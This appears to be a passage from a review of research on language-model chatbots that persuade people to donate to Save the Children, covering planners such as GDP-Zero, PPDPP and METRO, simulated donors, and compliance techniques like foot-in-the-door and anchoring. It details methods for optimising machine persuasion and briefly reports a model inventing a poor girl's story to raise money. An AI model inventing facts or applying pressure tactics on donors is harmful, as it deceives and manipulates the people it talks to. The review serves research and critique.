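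2. **Expansion.** ChatGPT suggests the next act 15 times. The program turns these suggestions into a probability for each act, called the prior.
3. **Evaluation.** The program adds a question to the imagined conversation, asking whether the persuadee would be interested in donating. ChatGPT answers as the persuadee ten times. Each answer scores between −1 (no donation) and 1 (donation), and the average is the value, v.
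4. **Backpropagation.** The program uses v to update its record of every act that led to this point.

In the selection step, the program picks the act with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after act a. P(a | s) is the prior, N(s, a) is how often the program has tried the act, and N(s) is the total number of tries for all acts in that state. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours acts that have worked, and the second favours acts that ChatGPT suggested often but that the program has rarely tried. (The paper prints the formula without P(a | s), but the program calculates it, and the standard version of the rule includes it.)

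Suppose a persuadee has just written that charities waste money, and the program is considering three acts. The prior is 0.50 for asking for a donation, 0.33 for a credibility appeal and 0.17 for an emotional appeal. Every Q starts at 0, and c is 1. The values in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Simulation | Score: ask | Score: credibility | Score: emotional | Sequence tried | Value |
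|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ask | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Credibility | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Credibility, ask | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.29 | Credibility, ask, emotional | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Emotional | 0.2 |

The scores tie at first, so the program starts with the act that ChatGPT suggested most often, which is to ask for a donation straight away. This goes badly, and the search moves to the credibility appeal. In the third simulation, asking works better after this appeal, and the appeal's average rises to 0.4. The fourth simulation ends in a refusal, which lowers the average to 0.1, and the program then tries the emotional appeal.

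After the last simulation, the program chooses the act it has tried most often, here the credibility appeal, with three tries. The emotional appeal has a higher average (0.2), but that average comes from a single imagined reply. The program would try the emotional appeal again in a sixth simulation. Five simulations are too few for a reliable choice.

A Go program can store the exact position after each move, because a move always leads to the same board. But the same appeal to a donor can get many different replies, and a program that stored one odd reply would base the rest of its plan on it. So GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of acts and writes up to three versions of the conversation for each sequence. This "open-loop" search mattered more than any other part the researchers tested. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, ChatGPT as judge picked the planned replies over the human persuaders'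 replies 45% of the time. Without the open-loop search, the figure was 39%, about the same as with no planning (38%).

Planning improved ChatGPT's own replies less. On 154 turns from PersuasionForGood, the judge preferred planned replies to unplanned ChatGPT replies 51% of the time with ten simulations and 59% with 50, but running 50 simulations took over 12 minutes per reply. Starting Q at 0.25, which encourages exploration, gave 58% with ten simulations. The researchers used this setting in live chats, where each reply took about 35 seconds.

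Crowd workers then each talked to one of three chatbots. They rated GDP-Zero 4.38 out of 5 for being convincing, compared with 4.10 for ChatGPT without the search and 4.11 for ChatGPT following the preset order of strategies from the 2022 system. They also rated GDP-Zero less manipulative than plain ChatGPT (2.29 compared with 2.96). The average stated probability of donating was 0.79 for GDP-Zero and 0.73 for plain ChatGPT, but with about 40 people per group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure actual donations. Of the 216 people who took part, 74 never completed the survey. People annoyed by a chatbot were probably more likely to quit, so the ratings leave out some of those it failed to persuade.

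### A small model that steers a large one

GDP-Zero runs a new search for every reply. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, instead trained a planner in advance. The planner, PPDPP, is a version of RoBERTa that reads the conversation and picks a dialogue act. A program turns the act into a one-sentence instruction for a large language model, which writes the reply. Only the small planner is trained, so the method also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

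PPDPP first learns to imitate the acts in conversations that people have labelled. It then practises in 1,000 conversations between two language models, one of which follows the planner's instructions while the other plays the user. A third model judges after each exchange whether the first has reached its goal. Each exchange without success costs 0.1 points, and the conversation stops after eight. After each conversation, the program adjusts the planner's parameters, θ:

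θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen act more likely. R is the total reward from that act to the end, and α sets the size of the step. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of α, which would make successful acts less likely and is presumably a misprint.)

For example, if a donation is worth 1 point and the persuadee agrees in the fourth exchange, the first act gets R = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the planner becomes more likely to choose it in similar situations. If the persuadee still refuses in the eighth exchange and a refusal is worth −1, the first act gets −1.7 and becomes less likely. The reward doesn't identify which of several acts led to the donation, but over many conversations the acts that help should earn higher rewards on average.

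Deng and colleagues tested the PPDPP planner on haggling, emotional support and language tutoring, not on donations. The haggling results still show how strongly the planner depends on its reward. When the researchers rewarded it for buying cheaply, it obtained 34% of the possible discount, up from 23%, but reached a deal 61% of the time, down from 66%. A donation planner that learns from the size of the gift could likewise ask for more and lose some people who would have given a little.

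### Drawing rules from old conversations

In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract advice from the human conversations in PersuasionForGood, instead of training a model to imitate them. For each persuader message, a language model judges from the persuadee's next reply whether the message helped. The model then writes a short rule about what to do in such a situation if the message helped, or what to avoid if it didn't.

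The METRO program also groups similar moments from different conversations into 150 clusters. For each cluster, it builds a tree of what persuaders did next and how often each path ended in a donation. A single success in one try could be luck, so the program scores each path partly by the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate. That lower end is 0.21 for one success in one try and 0.60 for 30 successes in 40 tries.

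During a live chat, METRO finds the cluster closest to the current conversation. It retrieves the path with the best record and five short rules that fit the potential donor's last message. A language model adapts these to the situation before writing the reply. This takes one extra call to the model per turn, far fewer than GDP-Zero's search needs.

METRO has the same problem with cause and effect as the 2019 analysis of strategies, since persuaders may have tended to take a successful path with people who were already willing to donate. Comparing only similar moments helps, but two people can write much the same thing and not be equally willing.

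Yang and colleagues tested eight methods on the donation task, each with 200 simulated donors and with human volunteers. All the persuaders used GPT-3.5, a model from the time of the first ChatGPT. A conversation counted as a success if, within eight turns, a language model judged that the simulated donor or volunteer had agreed to donate.

| Method | Success with simulated donors | Success with volunteers |
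|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Choose a strategy, then write | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Reason about the situation, choose a strategy, then write | 68.0% | 53.3% |
| Feedback from a second model | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| GDP-Zero | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| PPDPP | 73.0% | 63.3% |
| PRINCIPLES (rules drawn from simulated conversations) | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| METRO | 78.0% | 66.1% |

Planning seems to help GPT-3.5, but the table doesn't show which method is best. METRO succeeded with only two more of the 200 simulated donors than PRINCIPLES did. When the researchers varied how many rules and paths METRO used, its success rate ranged from 72.5% to 78%, and the table gives the highest figure. METRO still reached 75.5% on the donation task when it used rules drawn from haggling over second-hand goods, so most of the benefit may come from having a plan at all rather than from knowing how to ask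 for donations.

### Leaving the plan to the model

Chen and colleagues tested the tool interface without a separate planner and let the model choose its own strategy. GPT-6-Luna played the donors, using the 200 donor descriptions from METRO, each combining a personality trait with a decision-making style. Each donor had $2 to give from and took part three times under each condition with each model, for 600 conversations per condition and model.

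| Condition | Qwen3.8-Flash: average gift | Share who gave | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: average gift | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, no reasoning | $0.63 | 85.2% | $0.66 | 93.2% |
| Ordinary chat with reasoning | $0.68 | 95.3% | $0.67 | 93.0% |
| Tool interface with reasoning | $0.76 | 96.7% | $0.69 | 93.2% |

The tool interface itself seems to contribute to Qwen's improvement, perhaps because developers now train models heavily on long tasks with tools. Keeping the earlier reasoning in view does not explain the improvement by itself, since the average gift was $0.67, no better than before, when the researchers kept that reasoning in an ordinary chat. With the tool interface, Qwen also used 60% fewer tokens to reason before each message, and DeepSeek used 82% fewer.

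Almost every simulated donor gave something under both reasoning conditions, so Qwen's gain came mostly from larger gifts. The gain was concentrated among donors to whom the ordinary version had mentioned a sum below $1 in its opening message. Because each conversation ended with the first donation decision, a small suggestion could become the final amount.

For Qwen, the 8-cent difference is several times the variation between the three repeats, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But every repeat used the same 200 descriptions, with GPT-6-Luna playing the donors. The repeats therefore show that the result is stable with GPT-6-Luna as the donor, but they don't show whether people would give 8 cents more.

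### Why simulated donors give so often

In these conversations, 85% to 97% of simulated donors gave. In 2019, 54% of human persuadees did.

The 2019 persuaders were crowd workers, and a 2026 language model may be better at persuasion. The sum at stake differed too, but this probably explains little of the gap, since only 50% to 72% of people gave to the chatbots in *Refine and Imitate*, where they also had $2 to give from. But those chatbots were much weaker. No one has published a test of the 2026 persuader on people, so we don't know how much of the gap is due to better persuasion.

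The simulated donor also gives up nothing by donating, since it cannot spend the $2, and the researchers note that their experiment involved no real money. It donates in its reply to the persuader, and that decision is final. The simulation leaves out the step from 2019 in which people entered their donations privately, and many went back on what they had promised.

Language models also seem to overestimate how often people keep their promises. *Words or Deeds* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on recordings of a game in which 42 people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an AI agent or defect, and could talk to it before each choice. When a player announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game, the models gave an average probability of 69% that the player would follow through, but players did so only 40% of the time. In rounds where players broke their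 word, the models predicted the choice correctly 65% of the time without the dialogue and 17% with it. The study tested only prediction, but a model that expects people to keep their promises will probably also simulate donors who keep theirs.

Another likely cause is that models tend not to refuse. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, tested this on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the preceding messages and wrote the customer's next one. A second model then rated this message and the real one on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

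The simulated messages were only 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who eventually paid, but 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. The customers who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, while their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5%. Simulated customers asked about the price where real ones wrote that they were busy and then stopped replying.

Adding a line to the prompt saying that the simulator could be bored, curt or impatient cut its average bias to about a fifth. The difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, and Chen concludes that better instructions don't solve the problem. But even a perfect simulator would show such a difference, because it has no information about how the conversation will end, whereas a real customer's next message partly reflects what they are about to decide. It would therefore seem too keen compared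 with people who later refuse and not keen enough compared with people who later pay. These errors would cancel out on average, so the average bias is the better measure of the fault, and by that measure the instruction worked quite well. Donation researchers could easily try the same.

The success rate also depends on the mix of simulated donors. In the METRO test, 98% of those described as agreeable gave, compared with 45% of those described as neurotic. The researchers included equal numbers of each type, and a different mix would have produced a different overall rate with the same persuader. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) also lists bias, drifting behaviour and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt among the problems with such simulators.

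### What a gain on simulated donors is worth

Researchers have often checked their simulators by asking whether they sound human. For Deng and colleagues, two annotators compared single messages ChatGPT wrote in the user's role with messages people wrote, and found ChatGPT's more natural in 49% of cases and the human ones more natural in 14%. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), which covers donation and emotional-support chats, annotators tried to tell simulated users from real people. A simulated donor can pass either test and still donate far too often, because neither test compares its decisions with people's.

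The METRO experiment gives the most direct comparison of simulated donors with human volunteers. The eight methods averaged 69% success with simulated donors and 54% with volunteers, and every method did worse with volunteers. The methods' ranking changed less, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the two orders, and METRO came first in both. But feedback from a second model seemed not to help in simulation (61.5% success, compared with 62.0% for plain instructions), while with volunteers it raised success from 33% to 58%.

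The test with volunteers is also weak evidence. The five volunteers were members of the researchers' own group and other colleagues, and each had 12 conversations with every method. With about 60 conversations per method, METRO's lead over PPDPP is only one or two conversations. A language model again judged success from what the volunteers wrote, not from any payment, so even this comparison doesn't show how simulated donors differ from people who give real money.

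Simulated targets can be harder to persuade than people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that both human persuaders and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded more often with people than with a bot designed to respond rationally. People volunteered information that the bot did not. The bot was not a language model playing a person, but the result shows that whether a simulated target is easier or harder to persuade than a person depends on how researchers build it.

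A gain on simulated donors shows that one persuader raises more than another from the same donors under the same conditions. This helps find faults and rule out versions that fail even with donors who are easy to persuade, and it is inexpensive. It cannot show how much more real people would give, and it is least reliable for methods whose effect depends on how people react to pressure. In Chen's sales data, 75% of simulated customers were still considering the purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real ones, so a persuader trained on such simulated customers would learn that pushing is safer than it is.

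This problem is a bigger risk for GDP-Zero and PPDPP than for METRO, because the first two use simulated replies to decide what to do. METRO's advice comes from human conversations, and it needs simulated donors only for testing. In GDP-Zero, ChatGPT writes both the appeals and the persuadee's simulated replies, so the search may favour arguments that work on ChatGPT.

One way to improve the simulators is to separate what the target believes from what it writes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulator that breaks each of the persuader's messages into individual claims, updates a set of probabilities for the target's beliefs, and then writes a reply. A simulated donor built this way could stay polite while becoming less willing to give. The paper also includes persuasion experiments with 171 people.

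Testing on people instead of simulated donors is also fairly inexpensive. Researchers would need about 370 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65% in the share who give. At $2 per person, comparing two versions would cost about $1,500, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

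## From introducing the charity to asking for an amount

With reasoning switched on, the models that Chen and colleagues tested on simulated donors sent an average of two or three messages per conversation. Human persuaders in PersuasionForGood had to take at least ten turns. A full conversation begins with a greeting and a question about whether the persuadee has heard of Save the Children. The persuader then gives the charity's credentials, describes the children's need and explains how a donation works. Next, the persuader proposes a donation, asks for an amount, sometimes requests more, and confirms the donation. Some pairs skip stages or return to them.

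Wang and colleagues counted how often each strategy occurred at each turn of the 300 labelled conversations. Source-related inquiries, such as "Have you heard of Save the Children?", came mainly in the first three turns. Credibility appeals were more common near the beginning. Logical and emotional appeals had similar patterns and were frequent in the middle, while donation information was more common later. Personal stories, self-modeling and foot-in-the-door sentences were spread fairly evenly throughout.

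Much of this order follows from what the persuadee needs to know, because people rarely ask how their money will reach a charity they have never heard of. Donation information comes late, which is another reason to doubt that it causes giving, since persuadees who are still discussing payment by then are probably more willing to give.

These counts show when persuaders argued, but not when they asked for money. The coders had separate labels for proposing a donation, asking for a specific amount, asking for more and confirming the donation, but the charts cover only the ten strategies. Reading whole conversations is a better way to see how a request develops.

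### A human pair who agree on 30 cents each

The sample conversation in *Persuasion for Good* has nine exchanges, and the persuader doesn't propose a donation until the seventh.

The persuader opens by asking whether the persuadee is interested in protecting children's rights. The coders labelled this a source-related inquiry, although it doesn't mention the charity. Almost anyone would say yes. The persuadee does, and asks what the persuader has in mind. The persuader names Save the Children and writes that donations are essential for children's health, education and safety. The persuadee wonders whether this is the group through which people used to "sponsor" a child.

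The persuader sends a link to the charity's website instead of answering, then turns to Syria, where violence had reportedly killed or injured 1,000 children in the first two months of 2018. The persuadee says they can't imagine growing up in a war zone. The persuader doesn't return to the question until the fourth exchange, when they confirm that donors can sponsor a child and choose the location. The coders labelled everything the persuader wrote up to this point as a credibility appeal, except the opening question and the two sentences about Syria.

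The persuadee then asks whether the persuader has a connection with the charity. The persuader doesn't, but wants to donate some of the pay from the survey. After a brief exchange about where the money comes from, the persuadee asks again, "What do you have in mind?", this time to find out the amount. The persuader asks for "some small percentage" of the reward without giving a figure. The persuadee offers to match whatever the persuader gives.

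That offer leaves the amount open, so the persuader suggests the full $0.30 and says that if the persuadee gives it, the persuader "will have no moral right to donate less". The persuadee calls this kind and mentions running a small aid organisation in the Philippines, where a little money does a surprising amount of good. The persuader agrees that small sums can mean a lot to people in poor countries and proposes that both give their full reward. They settle on $0.30 each, which the persuadee imagines buying rice, flour or bandages.

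Within two messages, the persuader went from asking for a small percentage to asking for everything the persuadee had earned. This fits Wang and colleagues' definition of foot-in-the-door, in which the persuader makes a small request, gets a yes, and then makes a larger request. But the coders labelled the larger request as self-modeling. They gave the foot-in-the-door label to a later remark that small sums mean a lot, which the persuader made after suggesting the maximum, when no larger request was possible.

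The technique may have contributed little to the result, because this persuadee helps run an aid organisation, asked twice what the persuader wanted, and offered to match the donation before hearing any figure.

### Jessie asks for more than a dollar

In the human conversation, the persuadee asks five questions, and the persuader's answers lead to the request. In the sample chat from Shi and colleagues' experiment with Jessie, the chatbot with a fixed agenda, the persuader asks most of the questions.

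Jessie greets the user and asks whether they have heard of Save the Children. The user has heard a bit and wants to know more. Jessie describes the charity in one sentence and, in the same message, asks whether the user has donated to a charity before. The user gives to a local rescue mission and an animal shelter. Jessie asks about the dangers children face in areas of conflict, and the user is "somewhat aware" of them and greatly bothered by them. Finally, Jessie asks whether the user has kids. The user has two and hates to think of any child suffering.

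By now the user has supplied most of the case for giving, and Jessie has hardly argued. Psychologists have found that asking people about a behaviour can make them more likely to do it, which is called the question-behavior effect. Shi and colleagues expected personal questions to help most. The questions make the sample chat read well, but there is no sign that they raised donations across the whole experiment. People who got no questions before the proposal donated slightly more often than the others, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

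In one long message, Jessie asks whether the user wants to donate, adds remarks about the refugee crisis in the words of a human persuader, and gives the practical details. The user can choose any amount from $0 to the full $2 payment, and the research team will deduct it and pass it on. The user offers $1. Jessie thanks the user and asks, "Any chance you would consider making a greater donation?" The user writes, "I would like to make it $2 actually!" Jessie asks for the amount once more, the user confirms it, and they say goodbye. After the conversation, the user did donate $2.

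Jessie asks for more as a fixed step, not because an offer is small. Whenever it detects an agreement to donate, it asks for the amount if the user hasn't given one, asks for more, and then confirms. Shi and colleagues describe no exception for someone who has already offered all $2. Because this step applied to everyone who agreed, the experiment cannot show how much it added to donations. The researchers could have measured this by omitting the request for a random half of those people.

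Jessie's agenda also has an item called foot-in-the-door, but it comes much later and only for people who haven't agreed yet. Shi and colleagues give the example "even $0.01 would help a lot". So Jessie, like the human pair, does something close to foot-in-the-door without the label and uses the label for a different technique. The two techniques have separate histories and, as far as anyone knows, work differently.

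### A small request before a larger one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, a caller asked housewives in California a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller phoned again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through cupboards to list household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the larger request.

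In Freedman and Fraser's second experiment, a visitor asked people to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to allow a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard in their front yard. 76% agreed, compared with 17% of people who had not had the earlier visit. Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who has done a small favour starts to see themselves as someone who does such things, and acts accordingly.

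Later research has not reproduced effects of that size. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication in two countries. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either. The paper also notes that reviews of the many studies since 1966 tend to find small effects.

Timing is a bigger problem for a chatbot. Freedman and Fraser waited days or weeks, whereas a persuader in a chat asks again within seconds. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) tested this difference. People who had agreed to a small request received a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. They were more likely to agree than people who received only the larger request, except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, they were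 less likely to agree.

In a donation chat, the second request follows the first without a pause. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, cite earlier work in which too short a delay produced resistance and weakened the foot-in-the-door technique. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, suggests that results vary so much because a first request can set off several psychological processes at once. For example, wanting to be consistent makes a second yes more likely, while reactance, the urge to push back against pressure, makes it less likely. The pressure is probably more obvious when there is no pause between the requests.

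Asking again, as Jessie did, may still raise more money even if an immediate second request makes people less receptive. Chartrand and colleagues measured whether people agreed to the larger request and counted a refusal as a failure, but Jessie's user had already offered $1. If the user had declined to give more, the $1 would still have stood, unless the user was annoyed enough by the question to type a smaller amount into the private box afterwards.

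### "Even a penny will help"

The sentence about one cent comes from a different line of research. For *Increasing Compliance by Legitimizing Paltry Contributions* (1976), Robert Cialdini and David Schroeder sent fundraisers door to door for the American Cancer Society. When the fundraisers added "Even a penny will help", the share of people who gave rose from 29% to 50%, and the average gift did not noticeably shrink.

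The fundraiser makes only one request, rather than asking for a penny and then a dollar, and hopes that nobody will give just a penny. The sentence makes refusing harder because someone who can't spare much no longer has a good reason to say no, and refusing a single penny looks mean.

Later research gives this explanation some support. *The Legitimization of Paltry Contributions as a Compliance-Gaining Technique* (2017) combines 34 comparisons involving 3,181 people and finds that such wording makes people more likely to give, with a correlation of 0.22. If half of the people asked gave something, that correlation would mean about 61% gave with the wording and 39% without it. The analysis attributes the effect to people's concern about how they look to others and their sense of how badly the charity needs the money.

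The average gift fell in the later studies. Across 11 comparisons with 1,531 people, the correlation between the wording and the size of the gift was −0.23, and the total raised was about the same with or without the wording. If the wording raises the share who give from 50% to 60%, the average gift can fall by a sixth before the total drops. Researchers will therefore think the wording works if they count donors rather than dollars.

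The 2019 labels put the two techniques in one category, since the example sentences for foot-in-the-door only say how much a small gift can do. Wang and colleagues found that this category had a coefficient of 0.06 for whether the persuadee gave, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is poor evidence against either technique. Most of the sentences may have been small-gift wording, which should have produced more givers if the later studies are right. But persuaders may also use such wording when the persuadee hesitates, which could hide an increase in giving.

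For a better test, a researcher could use the labels for requests to find conversations in which the persuader asks for an amount, gets a yes and then asks for more, and could analyse the small-gift sentences separately. Chen and colleagues already drew this distinction in the instructions they gave their persuader in 2026, which define foot-in-the-door as inviting a small commitment "before a larger request".

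Small-gift wording has another weakness in chats, because it seems to depend on people giving immediately. In *Legitimizing Paltry Contributions*, Reeves, Macolini and Martin found that the wording increased the number of people who gave on the spot, but virtually nobody gave when they had to mail the money later. This fits the idea that people were protecting their image, because the person who asked can't see whether they mail the money. A PersuasionForGood conversation falls between these cases, since the persuadee agrees in front of the persuader, then enters the real amount in private a few minutes later. Small-gift wording might therefore produce more promises than donations, though nobody seems to have checked this in the conversations.

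### Suggested amounts as anchors

A persuader who names a figure also sets an anchor, a number that pulls later judgments towards itself even when it has nothing to do with them. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

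A suggested donation can work in the same way, and it also indicates what the charity considers normal. J-PAL, a research network that summarises field experiments, describes one by Adena, Huck and Rasul (2014) in which a German opera house asked its visitors by letter to donate to a youth project. Some letters suggested €100, some €200, and some no amount. With the €200 suggestion, 21.9% of donors gave exactly €200, and gifts of that size were seven times as common as without a suggestion. Another 24.5% gave €100. The suggestions raised the average gift but reduced the share of people who gave.

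*How organizations can boost charitable giving* (Biddle, 2016) reports the same trade-off from research at the University at Buffalo. High suggested amounts brought larger but fewer donations than low ones. About three-quarters of charities suggested no amount in their online appeals, and the rest tended to suggest low amounts, often because they feared a backlash.

Low anchors may also have more influence than comparably high ones. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Suggesting Low Gift Amounts Can Drag Down Fundraising Results, Study Finds* describes 16 field tests and four laboratory experiments, with more than 22,000 participants, that generally showed this pattern. In one field test, visitors could pay whatever they wished, and those who saw no suggested amount gave an average of $3.24. Suggesting $5 barely raised that average, but a sign offering the choice of paying one cent or paying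 what they wished lowered it to $2.47.

Both sample conversations contain anchors. The human persuader first mentions a "small percentage" and later the full $0.30, and the pair end at $0.30. Jessie names no preferred amount but states a range from $0 to $2, and the user first offers $1, the midpoint. That may be a coincidence, since $1 is also a round number. But it shows how hard it is to keep anchors out of a conversation about money, because donation information often consists largely of figures, even though it seems neutral.

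### Opening with less than a dollar

To look for the effect of mentioning small amounts in their 2026 experiment, Chen and colleagues searched the persuader's first message in every conversation for a donation above zero and below $1. A mention such as "even $0.50 helps" would count, even though it isn't a request. They counted a donor as having received a low opening if any of that donor's three conversations under the same condition had such a mention in the first message.

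The table compares average donations in ordinary chat with reasoning and with the tool interface, in which the model sends its messages as tool calls.

| Which condition opened below $1 | Model | Donor descriptions | Ordinary chat | Tool interface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordinary chat | Qwen3.8-Flash | 88 | $0.57 | $0.78 | +$0.21 |
| Only ordinary chat | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 49 | $0.53 | $0.69 | +$0.16 |
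| Neither | Qwen3.8-Flash | 96 | $0.79 | $0.78 | −$0.01 |
| Neither | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 146 | $0.71 | $0.70 | −$0.02 |

The tool interface raised more money only where the ordinary version had opened with a low request. Qwen gained an average of $0.21 on 88 of the 200 donor descriptions. Averaged over all 200, that is about 9 cents each, enough to account for its entire improvement of 8 cents.

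The donors who received a low opening in the ordinary version seem to have been as generous as the others. Under the tool interface, the same 88 donors gave Qwen an average of $0.78, exactly as much as the 96 who never received a low opening. For DeepSeek the averages were $0.69 and $0.70. The persuader also couldn't see the donor's description, so it had little information about the donor when it wrote its first message. The difference between the groups in the ordinary version came from something in the conversation. The low figure is the obvious candidate, although openings with a low figure may have differed from the others in other ways, for instance by sounding more apologetic.

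Suggesting a low amount usually helps by getting more people to give, but nearly all of these simulated donors gave something anyway, so a low suggestion could do little except reduce the amount. About half of real people give, so with them a low suggestion might bring in enough additional donors to make up for the smaller gifts.

The simulation also rules out foot-in-the-door, because each conversation ends when the donor first decides to donate. If a persuader follows the instruction to invite a small commitment before making a larger request, the conversation ends as soon as the donor agrees to the small one. Under these rules, Jessie's user would have given $1. The experiment therefore shows that a small first figure reduces the donation when the persuader can't ask again. A test of the full technique would have to let the conversation continue.

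### Promises that people did not keep

A persuader can also start with a very large request, expecting a refusal, and then make the smaller request they wanted granted all along, a technique called door-in-the-face. *‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (Donovan, 2012) reports on an analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe of the first 35 years of research on the technique. It clearly made people more likely to agree to the second request, but its effect on whether they followed through was small (a correlation of 0.126) and not statistically significant. Feeley concludes that the technique may get people to agree to a donation without getting them to pay.

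The same gap between promised and actual donations appears in PersuasionForGood, whatever technique the persuader used. In the labelled conversations, 88 persuadees who had agreed to donate gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had promised, and seven gave more.

It is less clear what total these percentages are based on. Wang and colleagues write that they selected the 236 persuadees who agreed to donate, and that the 88 and the 22 make up 43% and 11% of them. But 88 is 37% of 236, and 22 is 9%. The published percentages fit a total of about 205. The researchers may have removed people who took part more than once, as they did in their other analyses of who donated. That step reduced the 300 labelled conversations to 252, and the same proportion of 236 would be 198, which is close to 205. About half of those who agreed to donate gave less than they had promised or nothing at all, whether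 the total is 205 (54%) or 236 (47%).

The amounts were tiny, so being unable to afford them probably doesn't explain the broken promises. Refusing is awkward during the chat, when agreeing is still free, but the donation box is private, so people can keep their money without disappointing anyone. In Wang and colleagues' data, more agreeable people seemed somewhat more likely to keep their word, but the result was not statistically significant.

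Shi and colleagues found the same behaviour with Jessie, including people who promised $2 and gave nothing. They compared promised and actual amounts among participants who believed the identity shown in the chat window, whether human or bot. Those who thought they were talking to a human had roughly twice the odds of entering a different amount from the one they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people want to look generous to another person and feel less of this pressure with a machine. Their measure also counts people who gave more than they had promised, so it doesn't show exactly how much money the broken promises cost.

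If the pressure to look generous inflates promises, a persuader who pushes for a larger sum during the chat may mostly get a larger promise, not a larger donation. Jessie's user went from $1 to $2 and then paid it, which is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the others who raised their offer also paid the larger amount.

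## Facts, invented facts and false personal claims

In published conversations with donation chatbots, people ask who founded Save the Children, where their money goes and how they can be sure nobody will misuse it. A human persuader can copy the answer from the charity's website. A language model generates an answer from what it learned in training, and a false answer reads as smoothly as a true one.

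*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a language model inventing a person while trying to raise money for Save the Children. The model told the story of Maria, a girl in extreme poverty who had dropped out of school to help her family and went back thanks to the charity. People who discover such an invention are likely to distrust everything else the chatbot tells them.

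### Why language models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace invented facts to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never has little to distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones. The researchers prove that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

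share of false statements among those the model writes ≳ 2 × share of statements it misjudges as true or false

(The right-hand side refers to a test in which half of the statements are true.) For facts without a pattern, the error rate should therefore be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

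In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge their progress with tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know".

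A chatbot that asks for donations often needs facts that appear on few web pages. Many pages describe what Save the Children does, but only a few may give the share of its budget that went to programmes in a given year, or tell the story of one particular child.

### Answering the question, then returning to the request

Early systems often didn't answer users' questions. When a student asked one chatbot who had founded the charity, it replied, "They are an international NGO". Researchers had built the chatbot by fine-tuning the language model BART on PersuasionForGood to work through a list of persuasion strategies.

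*Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* reports this exchange and describes a system that was meant to do better. The system, RAP (short for Response-Agenda Pushing), first responds to what the persuadee wrote and then moves the persuasion forward, all in the same message:

1. A dispatcher labels the persuadee's message with a dialogue act. It sends questions to a factual module and comments to a social module. A bare acknowledgement such as "I see" goes to neither.
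2. The factual module converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It finds the most similar question in the training conversations and returns the answer stored with it.
3. The social module is BlenderBot 2.0, a ready-made chatbot for small talk that can search the internet. RAP discards any reply that BlenderBot marks as potentially unsafe.
4. The agenda module, again a fine-tuned BART, reads the conversation together with the new response and adds the next of eleven dialogue acts, which run in a fixed order from greeting to goodbye.

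BART did not follow the agenda reliably after ordinary fine-tuning, so the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

L′ = L + α × [label of the generated sentence ≠ planned act]

The bracket is 1 if a classifier gives the sentence a different label from the planned one, and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, 62% of BART's sentences matched the plan, compared with at most 30% without it.

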